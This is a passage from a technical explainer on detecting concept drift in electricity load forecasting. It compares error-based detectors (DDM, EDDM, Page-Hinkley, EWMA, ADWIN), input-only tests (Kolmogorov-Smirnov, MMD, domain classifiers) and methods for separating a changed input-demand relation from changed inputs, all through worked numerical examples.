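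At an error rate of 0.16, errors are on average 1/0.16 = 6.25 half-hours apart, with a standard deviation of 5.73, so p′ + 2s′ is about 17.7. Using expected values again, the ratio falls below 0.90 about 310 half-hours into the colder winter and 480 half-hours after the insulation. Both delays are shorter than DDM's. However, the first 1,000 half-hours contain only about 160 errors, so p′ + 2s′ has a standard error of about 9%, and chance alone can use up most of the 10% margin. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* likewise warns that EDDM is sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms.

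For residuals in megawatts, EDDM needs a tolerance just as DDM does.

### Page-Hinkley

The Page-Hinkley test needs no tolerance, because it works directly on a series of numbers x_t, such as absolute residuals. It adds up how far each value exceeds the average so far:

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed over t = 1, …, T

where x̄_t is the average of the values up to time t and δ is a small allowance for harmless change. While nothing changes, each step subtracts about δ, so the sum drifts downwards. The test raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. A higher λ means fewer false alarms and longer delays.

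During the French lockdown, for example, the average absolute percentage error of a load forecast rose from 1.39% to 4.83%. If δ = 0.5 and there is enough history to keep the running average near 1.39%, each half-hour adds about 4.83 − 1.39 − 0.5 = 2.94 to the cumulative sum. A threshold of 100 would then trigger an alarm after about 34 half-hours, or 17 hours.

The test detects only increases. During lockdown the model forecast too much demand, so the residuals (observed minus forecast) became negative. A test on the signed residuals would have missed this drop unless it was also run with the signs reversed. Using absolute residuals avoids the problem but loses the direction of the error.

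The choice of input matters as much as the test's settings. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues applied the test to the error rate of two classifiers on four artificial streams with a sudden change. It missed the change in seven of the eight combinations when the error was averaged over the whole stream, but nearly always found it, with no false alarms, when only recent errors were used.

A drift detector can discount old losses in two ways. A sliding window averages only the latest w losses. A fading factor α multiplies the weight of every old loss by α at each step, so the total weight approaches 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.997, the total is about 333 records, or roughly a week of half-hourly data. On one stream, the average detection delay was 486 records with this fading factor and 725 with a window of 1,000. Testing the ratio of a short-term to a long-term average loss cut delays further, to 264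 records in the best case on that stream, but in some settings it caused false alarms and missed changes.

### The exponentially weighted chart

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, criticise earlier detectors because users cannot set how often false alarms occur. Their own detector compares a fast-moving average of the errors with a slow one. Let X_t be 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The fast average is:

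Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_{t−1} + λX_t

(λ is a weight here, unrelated to the Page-Hinkley threshold.) The slow average p̂ is the error rate over all records so far. The detector raises an alarm when:

Z_t > p̂ + Lσ_Z, where σ_Z = √(p̂(1 − p̂) × λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)^{2t}))

L sets the expected number of records between false alarms, and half of L is the warning level. Ross and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2, which gives the latest five forecasts two thirds of the weight.

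In the example, p̂ = 0.16 and σ_Z settles at about 0.122. For a rate of one false alarm in 400 records, their formula gives L ≈ 3.09 and an alarm level of 0.54. Three wrong forecasts in a row raise Z from 0.16 to 0.57, which triggers an alarm. Such a run occurs about once every 290 half-hours before the change, once every 84 in the colder winter and once every 119 after the insulation. The chart reacts quickly, but its alarms are weak evidence of a change this small.

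The printed formula for one false alarm in 1,000 records seems to contain a mistake. It gives L ≈ 2.30, which is lower than the value for one in 400, although rarer false alarms require a higher limit. With that L, two wrong forecasts in a row can trigger an alarm, and at a 16% error rate such pairs occur far more often than once in 1,000 records. It is safer to recompute the limits by simulation, which is how Ross and colleagues derived theirs.

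The chart adapts easily to residuals in megawatts, because the factor λ/(2 − λ) does not depend on how the data are distributed. With λ = 0.2, σ_Z is one third of the residuals' standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 300 MW, σ_Z is 100 MW, and L = 3 puts the limits at ±300 MW. In the earlier solar example, 1,000 MW of new panels makes clear-noon forecasts 600 MW too high. A steady bias of that size would push Z below the lower limit at the fourth half-hour. These limits assume that the residuals are independent, which is rarely true of load forecasts.

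### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, remove the need to choose a window length. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent losses and lets it grow while nothing changes. After each new record it tries every way of cutting the window into an older part of length n₀ and a newer part of length n₁. If the average losses of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, ADWIN reports a change and drops old records. The threshold is:

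ε = √((1/2m) × ln(4n/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁

δ limits the probability of a false alarm. The threshold shrinks as the shorter part of the window grows, so ADWIN detects large changes quickly but needs more records to detect small ones.

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 half-hours before the change, ADWIN needs about 3,870 half-hours to detect the colder winter. It would never detect the insulation, because ε cannot fall below the difference of 0.06 while the older part has only 1,000 records. A longer history helps ADWIN but slows DDM down.

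| Detector | Half-hours before the change | Delay, colder winter | Delay, better insulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 1,000 | 370 | 737 |
| DDM | 10,000 | 900 | 1,430 |
| EDDM | 1,000 | 310 | 480 |
| ADWIN, δ = 0.05 | 1,000 | 3,870 | never |
| ADWIN, δ = 0.05 | 10,000 | 920 | 2,370 |

ADWIN is slow here because its threshold holds for any losses between 0 and 1, whatever their variance. Common software uses a tighter threshold based on the observed variance, so it detects drift sooner. The order of the two cases is the same in every row.

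Residuals in megawatts have no fixed upper limit, so they must be capped before ADWIN can use them. An analyst could express the size of each error as a percentage of demand, cap it at 10% and divide by 10%, which gives losses between 0 and 1. If few errors exceeded the cap, the French lockdown would raise the average loss from about 0.14 to 0.48. After 10,000 half-hours of history, ADWIN would detect this increase in about 58 half-hours.

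### Recent comparisons

Newer tests give no clear winner among these detectors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* compares 15 methods by the AUC of the classifiers that retrain after their alarms. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two classes. With a decision tree that grows as data arrive, the average AUC on sudden drift was 0.63 for the exponentially weighted chart, 0.62 for EDDM and 0.60 for ADWIN. A detector based on Fisher's exact test did best, at 0.69. On gradual drift, the exponentially weighted chart, EDDM and ADWIN all averaged 0.60.

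An ensemble that continually replaces its weakest trees reached 0.94 on both kinds of drift, so how the model adapts seems to matter more than which detector triggers the adaptation. However, the comparison does not include detection delays or false alarms, and it leaves out DDM and Page-Hinkley. On the two real datasets, one group of detectors has almost exactly the same scores as another despite using different methods, so those results cannot be used to rank them.

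The choice of threshold may matter more than the choice of detector. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and method of adaptation. They also prove that perfect detection, with no delay and no false alarms, need not give the most accurate forecasts, because retraining after a very small drift can discard useful knowledge. Their third theorem, that time-varying thresholds can do at least as well as any fixed one, is less informative because a fixed threshold is a special case of a varying one and the theorem does not show how to find the best sequence.

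Their algorithm adjusts the threshold by comparing three models after an alarm: one that adapts to the latest batch of data, one that adapted a batch earlier, and the old model unchanged. If the old model forecasts best, the alarm was probably unnecessary and the threshold becomes stricter. If the model that adapted a batch earlier does best, the threshold becomes more sensitive. On a dataset of airline flights, this reduced one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. The gains were usually smaller. On a power-supply dataset, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.9% with DDM and from 70.4% to 71.9% with Page-Hinkley. In some tests where the model trained only after alarms, accuracy fell.

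### What an alarm establishes

If the detector's assumptions hold, an alarm is evidence that the forecaster's loss has risen by more than chance would explain. It does not establish that P(Y|X) has changed or that retraining would help. *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* uses "concept drift" for any change in prediction loss. Under that definition, the alarm in the colder winter would be correct, but it is a false alarm if concept drift means a change in P(Y|X).

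Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) study this gap mathematically in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*. They ask whether any single model could perform close to the best possible in both the old and the new period. If none could, the model must be adapted to get the best results. The original rule still performs close to the best possible in the colder winter, but no single rule does so both before and after the insulation.

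Hinder and colleagues prove that, under squared-error loss, very flexible models that forecast the probability of an outcome need to adapt exactly when P(Y|X) changes. The result depends on both the type of model and the loss. Suppose insulation has lowered the chance of high demand on a cold day from 60% to 55%. A model that forecasts probabilities should change its forecast, but one that can only predict "high" or "low" should still predict "high".

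Hinder and colleagues also find that covariate shift alone can make retraining necessary for linear regression, but not for decision trees. If demand rises by 0.2 GW for every degree below 15°C and is flat above that, a straight line fitted to a cold period will slope downwards, while one fitted to a warm period will be flat.

### Drift that leaves the error unchanged

The relation can also change without any rise in the average error. Suppose that insulation lowers the chance of high demand on cold days from 60% to 30%, as before, while more efficient appliances lower it on mild days from 10% to 2.5%. The share of cold days stays at 0.2. The error of the original rule is now:

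0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16

This is exactly the old error rate, so none of the detectors above has a rise to detect. Yet a retrained rule would forecast low demand on every day and be wrong only 8% of the time:

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08

Ross and colleagues set such cases aside as very rare and argue that detecting them is not a priority because performance does not suffer. Performance is no worse than it was in the past, but the operator in the example still makes twice as many errors as necessary.

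Drift can even reduce the error. If heat pumps raised the chance of high demand on cold days from 60% to 90%, the original rule's error would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. DDM would record this as a new minimum. The rule would still be the best one, but any forecast of the probability of high demand would be out of date.

Signed residuals in megawatts can also cancel. A model that forecasts too much demand at midday and too little in the evening may have an average residual near zero. The average squared or absolute residual would rise, unless forecasts at other hours improved by as much.

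### Label delay

An error-based detector cannot react until the true demand is known. Ross and colleagues assume that the true value is known immediately after each forecast. In load forecasting, the label delay is the time until the forecast hour arrives plus the further wait for the meter data.

A day-ahead forecast has a label delay of at least a day, but the forecast horizon does not delay detecting a change that has already happened. Yesterday's forecasts cover today's demand, so today's residuals are available as soon as the meter data arrive. Repair takes longer because a corrected model's first day-ahead forecasts are for tomorrow.

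The metering delay depends on whose demand the model predicts. Grid operators measure total system load continuously, so they usually know it within minutes or hours. Household readings often reach a supplier in daily batches or later, and can take a month or more if the meter can't be read remotely. With a metering delay of 30 days, DDM would raise its alarm about 45 days after the insulation instead of 15. Over those extra 30 days, a half-hourly forecaster with a 22% error rate would make about 317 errors, compared with 202 for a retrained rule with a 14% error rate.

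A supplier can compute the prequential error from the meter readings that have arrived so far. But the households whose readings arrive early may be unrepresentative. For example, homes with smart meters may also be more likely to have solar panels. If the supplier fills gaps with estimates based on past consumption, those estimates will follow the old relation and make the drift look smaller than it is.

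## What can be detected before the true demand is known?

A supplier that waits 30 days for meter readings still gets each day's temperatures immediately, and can get tomorrow's from a weather forecast. Detectors that use only a model's inputs can therefore react before the readings that an error-based detector needs have arrived. In a simulation in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), delaying the true outcomes by 10,000 records delayed detection by about 10,000 records. However, most published detectors need the true outcomes immediately, according to *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024).

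Input-only detectors compare a reference window of older records with a window of recent ones and test whether both could have come from the same P(X).

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test examines one input at a time. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference records in which the input is at most z, and F_rec(z) the same share in the recent window. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

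D = max |F_ref(z) − F_rec(z)|, over all values z

With n reference records and m recent ones, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

A model with 20 inputs needs 20 such tests, and if the inputs were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each test runs at the 0.25% level. This raises the factor 1.36 to 1.83 and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

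In the colder winter of the running example (case A), the share of mild days falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so D = 0.30. With 1,000 half-hours in the reference window, this gap exceeds the limit after 21 recent half-hours, or 39 if the model has 20 inputs, whereas DDM needed 370 half-hours. But the calculation treats half-hours as independent, and cold weather lasts for days, so a single cold day could set off the test in an ordinary winter.

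### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each input separately misses changes in how the inputs combine. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are cloudy, and the two are initially independent. Later, every cold day is cloudy and every mild day is clear. Both shares are still one half, so D = 0 for each input, but the share of days that are both cold and cloudy has doubled from 25% to 50%.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) covers all inputs together. It is the largest difference between the two windows in the average of f(x), where f can be any function in a chosen family of smooth functions. A kernel k(x, z), which measures the similarity of two records, defines the family. The square of the MMD is:

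MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and z and z′ from the recent one. MMD² is zero if the distributions are the same. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses the kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between records. This kernel equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones.

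If the kernel is 1 for two days of the same kind and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for a cold day and a mild one, the colder winter gives:

MMD² = 0.798 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.684 = 0.114

In the example with clouds, both Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics are zero, but MMD² is 0.10 when the kernel is multiplied by e⁻¹ for each input that differs between two observations.

Analysts usually use a permutation test to decide whether to raise an alarm. They pool the records, reassign them at random to two windows of the original sizes, and recompute the MMD, often hundreds of times. They raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the reshuffled values are at least as large as the original. The test assumes that the records are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that reordering them would not alter their joint distribution.

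*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compared these tests on 100 simulated variables. When every average moved by 0.01 standard deviations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests never missed the change. When only the correlations changed, they missed it 91% to 99% of the time, while an MMD computed in batches missed it 63% of the time at a correlation of 0.05 and 3% at 0.08. The study gave each method equal computing time, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests used 87,900 recent records and the batched MMD only 10,000. In another experiment with 5,000 records, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests missed the same change in averages 91% of the time. A year of half-hourly load data has only 17,520 records, so an operator is more likely to run short of data than of computing time.

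In *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024) replace the fixed kernel with a neural network that keeps learning from the stream. Their method is more flexible, but they too limit it to changes in P(X).

### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell recent inputs from old ones. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019) introduces a detector called D3. It keeps the latest w(1 + ρ) records, labels the oldest w of them 0 and the rest 1, and trains a logistic regression to predict these labels. D3 raises an alarm if the AUC is at least τ. The default settings are w = 100, ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.70, so D3 compares 10 new records with 100 old ones. After an alarm it drops the 100 old records; otherwise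 it drops the oldest 10 and waits for 10 more.

In the colder winter, even the best possible classifier has an AUC of only 0.65, because cold days also occurred before. Whether D3 raises an alarm at its default threshold of 0.70 therefore depends on chance. The alarm must also come within about 110 records of the change, because after that the whole window belongs to the new winter. With 10 new records and no change, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.096, so it would reach 0.70 in roughly 2% of checks, causing a false alarm about once every 11 days of half-hourly data. This estimate assumes that D3 scores the classifier on records not used to train it.

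Rabanser and colleagues use a significance test instead of a fixed AUC threshold. They train the classifier on half of the data and use a binomial test to check whether its accuracy on the other half differs from 50%. With equal numbers of old and new records, the best classifier in the colder winter is right 65% of the time, and about 43 held-out records are enough for an alarm at the 5% level. More data make this test more sensitive but would only bring D3's estimate closer to 0.65. A domain classifier can also help split a rise in error into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the changed relation.

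In tests on eight datasets, models retrained when D3 detected drift gave more accurate forecasts on average than models retrained using ADWIN, DDM or EDDM, even though D3 did not use the true outcomes. But Gözüaçık and colleagues chose D3's settings using the same eight datasets and left the other detectors at their default settings, so the ranking probably favours D3.

The table gives the values that these statistics approach as both windows grow.

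| Statistic | Value if nothing changes | Case A, colder winter | Case B, better insulation | Case C, more high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov D | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| MMD² | 0 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.028 |
| AUC of the best domain classifier | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.575 |

### Why no input-only detector can find the insulation

All three statistics have their no-change values after the insulation, and a better detector would do no better. The proof takes two lines:

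1. An input-only detector computes some statistic T(X₁, …, Xₙ), so its chance of an alarm, P(T > c), depends only on the distribution of the inputs.
2. If that distribution stays the same, so does P(T > c), whatever happens to P(Y|X).

Monitoring the model's forecasts, its confidence, or the disagreement between several models does not avoid the problem, because all of these are functions of the inputs.

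*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the same argument and reports that pure concept drift changed its monitoring metrics by exactly zero in every test window. The proof already guaranteed this result, so the test only confirms that the software works as intended. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the same limit with sampling noise. The study weakened one causal link in simulated data in 20 steps and left the inputs alone. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value for the input concerned stayed above 0.05 at every step. Another measure gave occasional alerts across the 22 inputs, but these also appeared before any drift and did not become more common as the drift grew.

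Many input-only detectors rely on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. Gözüaçık and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that D3 misses changes that occur only in P(Y|X) and reacts to harmless changes in P(X).

Concept drift and covariate shift often occur together in load forecasting, because most models use recent load as an input. If yesterday's demand were an input in the running example, the insulation would lower the share of high values in that input from 0.20 to 0.14. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the input, with 1,000 reference half-hours, would detect the change after about 1,050 more half-hours, whereas DDM would detect it after 737. This is consistent with the proof, since yesterday's demand is a true outcome that has already arrived. A supplier still waiting for its meter readings could not use this test.

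### Estimating label shift from forecasts

Input data can reveal more if the analyst is willing to assume which part of the joint distribution stayed fixed. Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, in which P(X|Y) is constant. A fixed model's forecast depends only on X, so on high-demand days it must then forecast "high" as often as before, and likewise on low-demand days. These rates form the confusion matrix, which the analyst can estimate from old records with known outcomes. In matrix form:

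distribution of forecasts = C × new class shares

Each column of C gives the distribution of forecasts for one true class. If C has an inverse, multiplying the observed distribution of forecasts by C⁻¹ gives the new class shares.

The rule in the running example forecasts "high" on 60% of high-demand days and 10% of low-demand days. If s is the recent share of "high" forecasts and π the unknown share of high-demand days, then:

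s = 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (s − 0.1)/0.5

In case C the rule forecasts "high" on 35% of days, which gives π = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. This estimate is correct and is available before any true demand has arrived. In case A the rule forecasts "high" on 50% of days, which gives π = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but the true share is 0.35.

| | Share of "high" forecasts | Estimated P(high) | True P(high) |
|---|---|---|---|
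| At first | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Case A, colder winter | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Case B, better insulation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Case C, more high demand | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Correcting the model with the wrong estimate would raise its error in the colder winter from 25% to 65%. Moving P(high) from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of high demand by 16. The corrected probability of high demand on a mild day would be 0.64, when the true figure is still 0.10, so the model would forecast high demand every day. Lipton and colleagues recommend their correction as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold, which is poor advice for weather-driven demand.

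An analyst who assumed covariate shift instead would keep the old P(Y|X) and calculate 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, which is right for the colder winter. In case C, the same assumption would give 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.275, but the correct value is 0.5.

To check for label shift, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old records to match the estimated class shares, then testing whether their inputs resemble the recent ones. This check is useless in the running example because, with π = 0.8, the reweighted share of cold days is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as in the colder winter. More detailed inputs would help. Suppose that the 80 mild days were originally 40 cool and 40 warm, with the same 10% chance of high demand, and that the colder winter has 50 cold, 40 cool and 10 warm days. Label shift would imply 25 cool and 25 warm days, so a large enough sample would reveal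 that the label-shift assumption is false.

The method also requires old examples of every class and a model whose forecasts differ enough between classes. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the sampling error, so with 100 recent days in case C, the estimate of π has a standard error of about 0.095. For demand in megawatts, an analyst would first have to group the values into classes.

### How well label-free detection works

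Rabanser and colleagues ran the standard early comparison of these tests on two sets of small images. They altered the images or the mix of classes in ten ways and recorded how often each test detected the change.

| Test | 100 recent images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on a classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
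| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's outputs was the best way to detect changes overall, even changes that were not label shift. A change in the distribution of forecasts is thus a reasonable alarm signal, although the class shares calculated from it can be badly wrong. Every test had difficulty detecting changes that affected only a tenth of the images.

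In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated three of the tests and got detection rates that differed from the original ones by an average of 0.03 to 0.053. The rates varied widely with the kind of change. With 1,000 images from the harder dataset, all three tests detected about 60% of cases in which both the images and the class mix changed. When images were altered to fool a classifier, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected no cases and MMD detected 7%.

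The same researchers then planted artificial drift in 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised an alarm at every position in the stream, with or without drift. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the windows by D ≈ 0.20 because of the study's sampling, which hid the real change of about 0.06. The same mistake can occur in a load dataset that includes a meter number or a running date. An approximate MMD detected 80.4% of the positions with strong drift, with 3.2% false alarms, but none of the positions with weak drift.

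These MMD results are consistent with the proof because Pullu and colleagues included an outcome column in the data they tested. On artificial streams in which only P(Y|X) changed, their multivariate tests, which again included the outcome, detected the drift in all five families of data. Tests on single inputs detected it in only one family, whose generator had a flaw. Some studies call such methods "unsupervised", so readers have to check whether the tested columns include the outcome.

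Changes in the inputs can also be a poor guide to loss of accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tests this on a task that, like load forecasting, uses squared error. An input-drift detector set to give 5% false alarms on a familiar kind of radio channel raised an alarm in 43% of windows from another channel where the model still worked well, but in only 13% of windows from a channel where the model did very badly. A monitor that estimated the error on held-out data, averaged over five windows, detected 96% of the harmful changes with 8% false alarms. The nearest equivalent for an electricity supplier would be early readings from smart meters, which may not represent all customers.

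*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also criticises shift detectors for reacting to harmless changes. Its method, D3M (unrelated to D3), monitors disagreement between models and provably detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions about how the data change. Some such assumption is necessary, because models that had learned the old relation would still agree with each other after the insulation.

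### Uses in load forecasting

Input monitoring is most useful when the inputs leave the range of the training data. If the highest temperature in the training data is 34°C and tomorrow's forecast is 37°C, a range check can warn the operator a day before the demand occurs. A two-sample test would need many such hours to detect the change. The warning does not mean that customers will respond differently to temperature. Unusual combinations, such as extreme cold on a public holiday, need a multivariate method because each value may have appeared separately in the training data.

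Input detectors can also catch concept drift caused by broken sensors. Suppose a weather station starts to read 3°C too low. Recorded temperatures fall, and their relation to demand changes too, because a reading of 2°C now means it is 5°C outside. A test on that station alone might take weeks to detect the fault, because ordinary weather varies by much more than 3°C. If a neighbouring station normally agrees to within 1°C, comparing the two would reveal the fault within hours.

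Routine alarms about P(X) are less useful because P(X) changes between summer and winter every year. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) treats input signals as early indicators and uses a delayed error rate to detect concept drift. Its system combines six signals by a modified majority vote. Only two of the six use true outcomes, so a plain majority vote would not raise an alarm after a change like the insulation. A load forecaster would do better to keep input alarms and error alarms separate.

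An input alarm can also help decide which true outcomes to obtain first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the model's accuracy on the records that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer outcomes than the full sample contained. A supplier could do the same by collecting meter readings early for the few days that least resemble the past.

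## How can a changed relation be separated from changed inputs?

Once the true demand is known for both the reference window and the recent window, an analyst can check whether the relation between inputs and demand has changed. The method has to compare demand at equal inputs. Zhu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* that an ordinary two-sample test on inputs and demand together can raise an alarm just because the inputs differ. In the running example, the colder winter changes P(X,Y) even though households respond to cold exactly as before.

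### Comparing similar days

The simplest approach is to sort the records into cells with similar inputs and compare demand within each cell. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, average the differences into one number, the posterior drift ("posterior" refers to the probability of an outcome once the inputs are known):

posterior drift = Σ_x [P_old(x) + P_new(x)]/2 × ½ Σ_y |P_old(y|x) − P_new(y|x)|

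The second sum, with its factor of ½, is the total variation distance between the two distributions of demand in cell x. If demand is recorded only as high or low, this distance equals the size of the change in the chance of high demand. The first factor weights each cell by its average share of the two windows.

In the colder winter (case A), both differences are zero, so the posterior drift is 0. After the insulation (case B), the drift is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In case C, where high demand becomes more common, the relation changes in all weather, so the drift is 0.275 × 0.257 + 0.725 × 0.208 = 0.22.

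These are the true values. Estimates from data are higher because chance differences between cells never cancel out. If nothing had changed and each window held 100 independent records, the estimated posterior drift in the example would average about 0.055, almost as much as the insulation causes. With 1,000 records per window, it would average 0.017.

More inputs make this worse. Webb and colleagues divide each numerical input into five bins, so six inputs give 15,625 cells, almost as many as there are half-hours in a year. Even two irrelevant inputs with five bins each would raise the average chance result from 0.017 to about 0.087. They also prove that the total variation distance between two distributions never falls when an input is added, so with many inputs it tends towards its maximum of 1 regardless of how much drift has occurred. They recommend measuring drift for a few inputs at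 a time, but the inputs left out then become hidden variables. If an analyst compares days by temperature alone, a recent window with more working days will seem to have a changed relation between temperature and demand.

With only a few cells, an analyst can run an ordinary significance test in each. Suppose the reference window has 1,000 half-hours, 200 of them cold, and the share of cold half-hours with high demand then falls from 60% to 30%. With a 2.5% level in each of the two cells, the fall is significant once the recent window has about 75 half-hours, 15 of them cold. DDM needed 737 half-hours. The comparison favors the cell test, which runs once at a time chosen in advance, while DDM checks after every record. Also, 75 half-hours is only about a day and a half, and half-hours from a single cold spell are far from independent.

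### Reweighting the old errors

An operator may mainly want to know whether a changed relation explains a rise in the forecaster's error. If only the inputs have changed, the model should still make the same share of errors on each kind of day, so the new error rate should be:

predicted error = Σ_x P_new(x) × old error rate at x

The original rule was wrong on 40% of cold days and 10% of mild ones.

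| | Predicted error | Observed error | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, colder winter | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Case B, better insulation | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.160 | 0.220 | 0.060 |
| Case C, more high demand | 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.045 |

When the inputs are continuous, the analyst can weight each old record by its density ratio r(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is how much more common its inputs have become:

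predicted error = (1/n) Σ r(x_i) L_i

Here L_i is the loss on old record i. In the colder winter, cold days have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and mild days have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Among 100 old records, the 8 errors on cold days then count as 20 and the 8 on mild days count as 5, which gives the correct error rate of 25%.

A domain classifier can estimate these weights. If the windows are the same size and π(x) is the estimated probability that a record is recent, then r(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)). On a cold day in case A, π(x) is 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and r(x) is again 2.5.

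Uneven weights make the prediction less precise. In the colder winter, 1,000 weighted records give about the same precision as 640 unweighted ones. If a temperature range grew from 0.1% of the old records to 10% of the new ones, each old record in that range would get a weight of 100. A sample of 1,000 old records would contain about one such record, and it would have a tenth of the total weight in the predicted error.

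The model must be the same in both windows, and the old errors must come from records it was not trained on. Otherwise, a gap between the old and new errors will appear even without drift.

The gap measures the net harm to one particular model, so it can be zero even when the relation has changed. When insulation and more efficient appliances together left the error at 0.16, the predicted error was also 0.16, so the gap was zero. In case C the relation changes more than it does after the insulation, but the gap is smaller because errors become rarer on cold days and more common on mild days. If heat pumps made cold days easier to predict, the gap would be −0.06.

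### Splitting the error over shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid very large weights by comparing the two relations only at inputs that are reasonably common in both windows. They define a shared input distribution S:

s(x) ∝ P_old(x) P_new(x) / [P_old(x) + P_new(x)]

Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the model's average loss at input x in each window. The change in error is then the sum of three terms:

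1. the average of R_old over S minus its average over the old inputs
2. the average of R_new − R_old over S
3. the average of R_new over the new inputs minus its average over S

The first term is large if familiar but difficult inputs have become more common. The second is due to the changed relation between inputs and demand. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

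| Term | Case A, colder winter | Case B, better insulation | Case C, more high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old inputs to shared inputs | 0.035 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 2. Changed relation | 0 | 0.060 | 0.086 |
| 3. Shared inputs to new inputs | 0.055 | 0 | −0.015 |
| Total change in error | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

For case C, the relation term is 0.086, almost twice the 0.045 gap from simple reweighting. The two figures differ because the methods average over different days. Cold days, on which the error fell, make up 35% of the new inputs but only 26% of the shared ones. Neither figure is more correct. The term would be 0.098 if s(x) were proportional to the smaller of P_old(x) and P_new(x), another option that Cai and colleagues consider. They find their conclusions depend little on this choice.

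The terms are estimated with a domain classifier, which gives the probability π(x) that a record with inputs x is recent. When the old and recent windows are the same size, each old record gets the weight π(x) and each recent record gets 1 − π(x). The weights are then rescaled to average 1. Before rescaling, no weight can exceed 1, whereas a density ratio has no upper limit.

One test of the method used US census data in which the change was known. A model that predicted employment without using education was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the fall to a changed relation. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without any training data from there. Education was a hidden variable, like insulation in the electricity example.

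They also trained models on samples with too many young people. When the sample had nobody over 25, most of the extra error was in the third term, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

These remedies do not always help. In the colder winter, the first and third terms are both positive, but neither reweighting nor new data would improve the rule, because it is still the best available. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that the division between those two terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

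### Conditional two-sample tests

A conditional two-sample test checks whether two relations differ by more than chance would explain. Let Z indicate which window a record comes from. If the relation is unchanged, Y is independent of Z given X, so once a day's inputs are known, its demand provides no further information about whether the day is old or recent.

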